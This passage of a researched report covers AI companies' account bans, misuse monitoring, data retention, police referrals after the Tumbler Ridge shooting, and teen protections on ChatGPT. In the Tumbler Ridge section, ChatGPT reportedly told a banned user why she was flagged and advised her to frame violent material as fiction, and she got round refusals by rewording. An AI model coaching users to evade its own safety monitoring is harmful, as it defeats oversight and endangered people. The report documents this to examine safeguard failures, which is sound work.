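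Bans far outnumber published cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
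| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The total of 11.4 million bans overstates the number of dangerous people banned. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, and it doesn't separate the reasons in these totals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy when it explained enforcement, so the figures may not all cover the same things. One person can also account for many bans, as the Bangladeshi case shows. Networks that create fake accounts in bulk may explain part of the increase in 2026, but the published totals can't confirm this.

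Anthropic's appeal figures leave outsiders with little idea of how often it bans the wrong person, because they suggest an error rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans in early 2026, which is a minimum for the error rate if reviewers overturned only mistaken bans. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and some honest users give up or open a new account instead. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but this is probably higher than the error rate for all bans, because people banned by mistake are more likely to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts.

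The jump in successful appeals, from 3% to 11%, could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. To appeal, users must log in with the banned account and fill out a form. Consumers banned for violating the usage policy can still export their data or delete their account.

Comparing companies by their number of bans would be misleading, even if they all published the figure. A high total could reflect widespread abuse, good detection or a product that is free to join. A company that blocks fake registrations will report fewer bans than one that closes the accounts later. Companies also offer their services in different countries, and may count individual accounts, whole organisations or clusters. In the romance scam case, for example, OpenAI reports banning "a cluster" without saying how many accounts it contained.

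A useful comparison would need at least the number of active accounts, the reasons for bans and the results of checking a random sample of bans. European law has made reporting somewhat more standardised. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows required templates, but it covers only the Claude features that fall under that law.

### What developers say about their monitoring

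In a survey published in July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues compared what companies say they do by reading the public safety frameworks of 11 developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. For each practice, they recorded whether a company described it explicitly, mentioned it only vaguely or left it out.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
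| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties (payments for finding flaws) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ways for employees to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Testing by simulated attackers | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tracing outputs or use in other companies' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

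More companies describe bug bounties than any other practice, though bounties are fairly easy to describe because a company has to advertise one for anyone to claim it. Only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly cover tracing outputs or use in other companies' products, although much misuse happens through those products. Meta's framework has no explicit entry for any of the eight practices.

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers documents and does not observe practice. They found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic's threat report describes months of tracking accounts. A company can also describe a monitoring programme that is badly staffed or rarely used. The survey is therefore better evidence of what companies have told the public than of how well they catch misuse.

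### The conflict with privacy

Monitoring requires a company to keep conversations that may contain medical questions, legal advice or unreleased software. Keeping them longer lets investigators find more, but it also increases how much a thief, a curious employee or a court order could expose.

Summaries like those Anthropic uses to spot misuse can also protect privacy, especially if they leave out names. For example, an analyst could learn, without reading anyone's messages, that many accounts are producing similar praise for a Kenyan minister. But to ban those accounts, a company must be able to trace the summary back to them, so their owners aren't fully anonymous. Removing names isn't always enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. And a system that shows only what many users have in common won't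 reveal a single user who is trying to poison someone.

Zero data retention gives customers stronger protection. Software still analyses each message before discarding it, as Help Net Security explains, so a classifier can block a dangerous request. But nobody can later search the conversation or connect it with others. Banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, but users of the virus-research platform also kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, even after Anthropic's bans.

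Anthropic limited its zero-retention option in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. The rule also covers future models with similar capabilities. Other models stayed under their existing terms, and consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes.

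The new rule put off some business customers, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced alongside its Claude Fable 5.1 model. The system entered public beta in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, says it is meant to find misuse spread across many requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, presents it as a way to detect misuse while keeping zero data retention.

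Under this arrangement, the customer stores the activity data in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps a record of who looked. Anthropic's automated systems check the data for misuse and send any warning to the customer, not to Anthropic's staff. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before Anthropic's announcement.

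Zero retention here means that Anthropic doesn't keep the data, though it still exists. This is an improvement for a bank, because its clients' files stay under its own control and investigators can still look for patterns over time. The bank also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the employee behind a strange request works in its security team. But the bank now needs staff to read the warnings, or they won't protect anyone.

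The arrangement suits cases where the culprit is a rogue employee or someone using a stolen key, because the customer has good reason to stop them. It is a poor fit when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. If the virus-research platform had received the warnings about its own users, it could have used them to learn which requests to disguise. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic checks customers before letting them hold the logs.

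## Deciding when to tell the police

Closing the account of a user who is planning violence takes away the chatbot, but the user can still act. The company therefore also has to decide whether to make a referral, which means telling the police about a user on its own initiative. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that chatbot companies may learn of planned violence without any clear legal duty to report it. In the best-documented case, OpenAI decided not to make a referral.

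### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a Canadian teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

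Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The magazine Mother Jones later obtained large parts of her chat history, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes what the magazine found. She told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained why the company had flagged her and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical. It sometimes refused her requests, but she could often get around the refusals by changing the wording slightly. On the day of the attack, she asked about the times when school shootings happen.

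On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public and gave it to the police.

BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reported that Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks later and came away disappointed. The justice minister threatened legislation. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, that if the company found the account it had banned in June today, it would refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter that Futurism dates to 23 April, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted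 the police.

Victims and the province are suing OpenAI in California. On 3 December a federal judge there ordered the shooter's chat logs to be released on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the order excludes conversations about weapons and explosives for now. OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. It is also contesting a demand by British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

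### Who decided, and on what grounds

OpenAI admits that it considered calling the police and didn't. The reason is disputed. O'Leary says the case fell short of the company's threshold because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". She doesn't mention any disagreement among staff in her letter.

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. British Columbia's own suit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled them, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The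 newspaper report and the lawsuits may therefore rest partly on the same few people, and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

| Claim | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI banned the first account and did not tell the police | Admitted |
| OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed the second account | Admitted |
| The June 2025 conversations showed a credible threat | Disputed: OpenAI says they did not meet its threshold at the time |
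| Investigators advised calling the police and senior staff overruled them | Alleged in lawsuits |
| Software flagged the second account before the attack | Unknown: OpenAI says it learned of the account afterwards, but has not answered Mother Jones' question about flags |

The answer affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If reviewers applied a strict rule correctly, a looser rule should lead them to report the next similar case. If investigators wanted to call the police and people with other responsibilities stopped them, new criteria will help only if the investigators' judgement also carries more weight.

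### From a flag to a referral

Five days after the date on Altman's letter, OpenAI published its procedure. It has four steps:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer examines it in context and decides whether to pass it on.
3. For a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
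4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

A user can lose an account without being referred to the police, and OpenAI says most of its enforcement for violence involves only the company and the user. The company has to be much more certain to involve the police than to close an account, which is reasonable because nobody can undo a police raid.

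OpenAI doesn't publish the structured criteria or say who makes the final decision. The second omission is awkward because the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that Altman and the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, approve referrals. A rule that named the staff who decide and required them to record their reasons would let a court or an auditor check such a claim.

### Why a target, a means and a time are too much to ask for

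O'Leary explains that OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. A spokesperson had described the threshold applied in June 2025 as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The new procedure still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but mainly changes what evidence reviewers will accept.

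A reviewer who waits for a user to reveal a target, a means and a time will miss many dangerous people, because people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Someone planning to attack their old school already knows where it is, and someone with a gun in the house may never mention how they would get one. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of dangerous users reveal each detail, independently of the others. Only one in eight would reveal all three. In practice a user who reveals one detail is probably more likely to reveal another, so the reviewer would miss fewer people than this, but still many.

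Van Rootselaar attacked almost eight months after OpenAI closed her first account. Few people would call an attack eight months away imminent, yet OpenAI says it would refer the same account to police today. Either reviewers now think those conversations suggested that violence might come sooner, or the company uses "imminent" more loosely than most people do. Outsiders can't predict from the published wording which cases OpenAI will refer.

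O'Leary wrote in her letter, 16 days after the attack, that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the revision apparently began before the attack. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to recent bans, it might have referred the June account in time. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year to see whether any should be referred to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company could routinely do such a review when it changes its threshold, at least for accounts it has banned for violence, which are far fewer than the messages it flags.

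Flexible criteria also have a drawback. When a user has not stated a plan, a reviewer has to rely on weaker signs, such as a grudge, a fascination with past killers or a long series of violent fantasies, and many people who show these signs never hurt anyone.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from May as saying that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, that staff had pushed for more, and that the legal team had argued for users' privacy. If the newspaper was right, the third-quarter rate, equivalent to over 800 a year, is roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier one. The looser criteria probably explain much of the rise, though OpenAI may also have detected more threats or changed how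 it counts.

OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September, so its 200 referrals came to roughly one for every six million users. Referrals are rare, but people outside the company can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few, because they don't know how many of those users were dangerous.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what OpenAI's announcement left out, including the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, and figures for earlier quarters. The number of cases that reviewers considered would be just as useful. If they investigated 250 users to make 200 referrals, they referred 80% of them, but if they investigated 20,000, they dismissed 99%, and the quality of those dismissals matters more than the referrals. OpenAI would also need to count false alarms and, as far as it can find out, users who attacked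 someone after reviewers had decided against a referral.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly talked with ChatGPT for two months about attacking police officers and killing his son, who was eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

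The Brazilian case is weak evidence for the October figure. Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter. The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for fantasies he would never have acted on. The chatbot's missing replies could help a court decide, since a threat reads differently if the chatbot was encouraging a story.

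In the same announcement, OpenAI described measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI said the measures would begin to arrive within weeks but gave no date for any single one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026), all users will also get less detail about previous attacks, and teenagers will get less about weapons.

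Ending a chat may interrupt someone who is working themselves up to violence, but it may also deprive investigators of their best source of information. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she carried on in another account that the company did not connect with her. After a pause, a user could likewise move to another account or another company's chatbot, so it would make sense for a reviewer to consider a police referral before the pause takes effect.

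OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. It should contain anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, outcomes or error rates, so the report may not fill the gaps in the October figure.

### When the police ask first

In a referral, the company contacts the police. More often, the police already have a suspect and ask the company for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts these requests separately. From January to June 2026, the company received 620 requests for non-content data (such as account details), 146 for content (such as conversations) and 28 emergency requests, which police generally make when someone's life may be in danger.

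The requests add up to 794 in six months, or about 400 a quarter. If the rate stayed similar over the summer, OpenAI received about two requests for every referral it made. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts, and the page's headline figures don't show how often OpenAI handed over data.

Police usually need a court's approval to get a suspect's conversations, so someone outside the company reviews the grounds before the police see the messages. When a company refers a user to the police itself, its staff decide whether the grounds are good enough. A person whom OpenAI refers by mistake may never learn who made the decision or what they had read.

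American law on voluntary disclosure is also not fully settled. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers of communication services may reveal about users' messages, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the December ruling, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the act would not restrict what chatbot companies volunteer to the police, and the companies' own policies would matter more.

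Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a third route, to a national clearinghouse. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times its referrals for violence. The difference partly reflects how common the material is, but the legal duty also leaves the company much less discretion over whether to report.

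### What other companies promise

Other large companies reserve the right to tell the police, but their policies are less detailed than OpenAI's. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data if it considers this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google tells users that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm, and mentions bomb threats and school shootings. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram provide for working with law enforcement when there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

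These statements allow companies to refer cases to the police but don't explain how staff decide when to do so. The phrase "necessary to protect" someone could cover a danger that is months away. OpenAI's word "imminent" seems to exclude such a danger, yet OpenAI says it would now refer such a case. The wording is therefore a poor guide to which company refers cases most readily. Referral counts would be a better guide if the companies agreed on what to count.

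### Should companies refer more people?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that failing to report a future killer does far more harm than sending a police officer on an unnecessary visit. The company may also be the only one who knows about a threat, because only its own systems and staff can spot one in a chatbot conversation, whereas any reader can report one on a public social media page.

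How much a referral achieves, however, depends on the police as well as the company. If one referred user in 1,000 would otherwise kill someone, and the police can prevent half of those attacks, it would take 2,000 referrals to prevent one attack. That might be acceptable if a referral usually led to a conversation with a local officer and a mental health nurse, but much less so if it led to armed officers at the door. Lowering the threshold also raises the number of referrals needed to prevent each attack, because the extra users are less dangerous on average and the police have less time for each.

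A case from social media shows how a warning can fail after it reaches the police. In September 2017 the FBI received a report of a YouTube comment whose author said he was going to become a professional school shooter. Agents couldn't identify him and closed the matter. In January 2018 someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line about his guns and his desire to kill, but staff never passed the information to the local office. Five weeks later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. More tips would not have helped unless the FBI handled them better. OpenAI's promise of a direct point of contact with Canadian police addresses part of this problem by giving referrals a definite destination.

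Opponents of a lower threshold worry mainly about harm to innocent people. In 2021, for example, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Threats of violence are harder to judge than photographs. The danger to an innocent user is also greater where the police are violent or political, and a company that operates worldwide can't assume that every force will treat a referral with care.

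The second worry is that people will avoid subjects that might attract attention. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the US government's mass surveillance in 2013. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so many of the people who stopped reading those articles presumably had nothing to hide. ChatGPT users might react the same way, though 200 referrals among more than a billion people may be too few for most of them to notice.

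For a company that wants to prevent violence, the most serious objection to telling the police is that people may stop asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before they tell a person. If they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody, and the company loses the chance to calm them down or direct them to a doctor.

Therapists have faced this problem for 50 years. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Many other states adopted some version of the rule, though some permit therapists to give a warning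 without requiring it.

Opponents of a duty to warn predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists. Psychotherapy continued, which counts against the strongest form of that prediction. But in a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring a warning raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their intentions, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, so a single comparison can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that a mandatory duty saves lives.

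The analogy also has limits that affect the threshold. California law now imposes the duty when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI has dropped a similar requirement for a target, so it now says it will act on less evidence than would trigger a therapist's duty. Yet its reviewers work from a transcript, perhaps written by someone using a false name, and have far fewer ways to respond than a therapist, who knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and can arrange treatment or a hospital stay.

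This suggests adding other responses before lowering the threshold for telling the police much further. Facebook tried something similar for suicide. From 2017 its software looked for worrying posts, and reviewers offered users help or, in urgent cases, called emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg said in November 2018 that responders had reached about 3,500 people in a year, but the figure doesn't show how many of them were in danger. OpenAI's April procedure mentions a planned "trusted contact", someone an adult user chooses to be notified when the user may need support. That person could ask the question that a reviewer can't. This would probably not have been enough for a user like Van Rootselaar, who took ChatGPT's advice on avoiding flags, because a user who wants to stay hidden can decline to name anyone.

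## Protecting children and people in distress

When a young user seems to be in danger, a company may be able to alert a parent instead of the police. It can also withhold material meant only for adults. Both measures depend on knowing which users are minors, and users can easily give a false date of birth when they sign up.

### Deciding who is a minor

To identify minors, OpenAI uses the age a user gives, a prediction based on how they use the account, and sometimes an identity check. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version. For other users, a model estimates whether the account belongs to a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, including how long the account has existed, the hours when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. The model also uses the general topics a user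 discusses. The prediction can change, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one.

Adults whom ChatGPT's age prediction model misclassifies as teenagers can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

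The most informative error rate comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The article found that the age-prediction system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so this error rate could have put up to 12 million of them in the adult version. The real number was probably lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the teen version whatever the model predicts. OpenAI has since strengthened the system.

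The error rate for adults matters too, because adults far outnumber minors. If the system mistook 2% (an invented rate) of 1.1 billion adults for minors, it would put 22 million adults in the teen version. With 88 million correctly identified minors, one in five accounts in the teen version would belong to an adult.

If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a teenager as an adult, the teenager loses the content limits and other teen protections. Only the teenager can correct the mistake, by verifying their age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. But the teenager may prefer the adult version and leave the mistake uncorrected. Even after a correction, the parent may have to link the accounts again.

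An adult classed as a teenager can keep using ChatGPT, but must show their face or ID to Persona, an identity-verification company, before doing things such as writing a romantic role-play. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who considered this an invasion of privacy. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI acknowledged ID checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers the compromise worthwhile.

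OpenAI says it chooses the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age. However, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, and none of the accounts moved to the teen version over many days of use, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged their age. The system may need a longer history, or it may give a lot of weight to the age stated at sign-up. A child who gives a false age at sign-up can apparently use the adult version for some time.

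Better predictions would probably require more personal data. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) points out that analysing behaviour to protect teenagers comes close to surveillance, but collecting less data can make the predictions less accurate.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after families sued AI companies over teenagers' suicides. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds instructions, classifiers and settings to ordinary ChatGPT rather than using a separate model.

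| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content limits | Reduce graphic violence, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting | Do not cover minors whom OpenAI treats as adults |
| Break reminders | Encourage teenagers to pause during long sessions | The teenager can ignore them |
| Quiet hours | Block ChatGPT at chosen times | Without a linked parent, the teenager sets them |
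| Study hours | Start new chats in Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers | The teenager can delete the "@study" prefix |
| Parental controls | Let a parent manage voice, image generation, memory and the use of chats for training | The parent cannot read the chats |
| Alerts | Warn a parent about possible suicide risk, self-harm, eating disorders or violence | Require linked accounts |

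According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version should also avoid romantic talk, and it should not suggest that it is conscious or feels anything, or lead teenagers to depend on it emotionally. These rules are meant to discourage teenagers from treating ChatGPT as a substitute for friends and family.

OpenAI sends parents alerts by email, text message or push notification. When it introduced them, it said trained staff would review a case before contacting a parent. The alerts include the general subject of the conversation but no quotes from it. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents if it closes a linked account over violent threats or acts.

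On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looked harmless and the user showed no sign of violent intent. This rule removes the need to infer why a teenager is asking, but a 17-year-old who hunts with her family may not get an answer about her rifle.

Users of any age will get less information about past mass attacks. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, even if the details are available online. Users can still ask about the victims and warning signs.

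### What other companies do

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The change removed teenagers' access to the feature most likely to create an emotional attachment, but the company still has to work out which users are minors.

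Google lets parents give children under 13 supervised access to Gemini through its Family Link service, and applies stricter content rules to teenagers. In 2025 it began testing software in the United States that estimates users' ages from signals such as search history and YouTube viewing. Google therefore has much more information for estimating age than a company that sees only users' conversations with its chatbot, but it also has to examine more of a person's life.

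Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reported that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including protections involving chatbots. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18.

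### Whether the protections work

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. The teen version refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed. Its messages were about half as long as before, which the institute considers helpful for a teenager in a crisis.

The institute used new, free accounts in the test of parental alerts described earlier. Testers played four teenagers: a 14-year-old who wanted a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who cut herself, a 17-year-old who was restricting her food, and a 16-year-old who was purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour.

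OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this requirement to a help page. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Only the accounts linked for longer provide evidence of a fault in the alerts themselves, though a three-hour delay is also a weakness if parents don't know about it.

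Two accounts that the institute used for weeks did trigger alerts. Before the launch, one received 541 prompts that psychiatrists judged serious enough to need crisis resources. It triggered two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first of those prompts. After the launch, another account received 251 serious prompts and triggered two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. Alerts may have become faster, but four are too few to be sure.

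The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager would have no protection the first time they mentioned suicide. But the accounts that produced no alerts were also free, new and sometimes only recently linked, so the test can't isolate the effect of history. A better test would send the same message from old and new accounts on the same plan, all linked for at least a day.

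Sending more alerts also has a risk. One test character, a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. An alert might save a child like her or put her in greater danger. Letting teenagers choose another trusted adult in advance could help in such cases.

ChatGPT also has to help teenagers directly. Three psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts in advance and decided that 201 needed a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch, ChatGPT omitted more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists considered necessary.

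OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen settings may not explain every difference in the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute didn't measure how often its graders agreed. It also gets some of its money from AI companies whose products it evaluates. It says it has complete editorial independence, and its harsh verdict doesn't suggest favouritism.

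Earlier tests found related problems. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's first parental controls with a simulated teen account and found weak age checks, delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content. The same month, Common Sense Media, the non-profit that runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots handled explicit suicide prompts better than warning signs scattered across a conversation. They sometimes offered medical explanations for what was a psychiatric emergency. OpenAI told Education Week (2025) that the assessment did not reflect all its safeguards, which included crisis hotlines and alerts to parents.

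### Should minors use chatbots at all?

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI would be like keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. It reports that in a single week, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. This shows that useful activity is common, but a teenager who uses ChatGPT for algebra may also discuss self-harm with it.

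The educational benefit also depends on how teenagers use the product. In the institute's tests with Study mode off, ChatGPT for Teens usually showed a reminder to do homework responsibly. It still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

The institute wants OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version and keep minors off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. It argues mainly that some failures, such as a poor response to a suicidal child, are too serious to accept even if rare. It also worries that parents will supervise less closely because they trust alerts that may never arrive. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), OpenAI accepts that responsibility for safety should not fall mainly on parents, which makes unreliable default protections harder to defend.

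A ban, however, would depend on the same age checks that now miss some minors. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth would get the adult version, without even the imperfect teen protections. Others might switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Companies can exclude minors on a large scale, as Meta did when it blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia, but that figure doesn't show how many children found another way in.

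Character.AI's approach avoids some of these problems by restricting an activity instead of the whole product. The case for OpenAI doing the same is stronger for emotional conversations than for schoolwork, because failures in those conversations can be the most dangerous. OpenAI's rules already discourage ChatGPT from acting as a companion, but the institute found that the chatbot still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person.

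### How many users are in distress

Most ChatGPT users are adults, so alerts to parents can't help most people in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of its roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of each of three problems. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so the table also shows how many people the same percentages would then represent.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People in October 2025 | Same share of 1.2 billion |
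| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person may appear in more than one row, so adding the rows could overstate the total. The last column is only a projection, since the percentages may have changed as the model and its users changed.

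To make the estimates, OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of each kind of distress, then used automated tools to look for matching conversations. It warned that small changes in method could change the results considerably because these conversations are rare. For example, if a tool wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million people in the suicide row would be there by mistake. The tools could also miss people who hid their intentions or described them indirectly.

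About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many suicidal people. The figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. But even a small failure rate matters at this scale. If ChatGPT responded badly to 5% of the people in the suicide row, that would be 60,000 people in a week.

### Responding to distress

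A chatbot's simplest response to someone in distress is to show a crisis hotline number. This takes little judgement and can connect them to a trained person, but it may seem dismissive if the chatbot offers nothing else. Vaishnavi J reports that teenagers judge from the tone of a refusal whether a system is worth confiding in, so a flat refusal could send them somewhere less safe. A supportive answer can encourage them to contact someone they trust.

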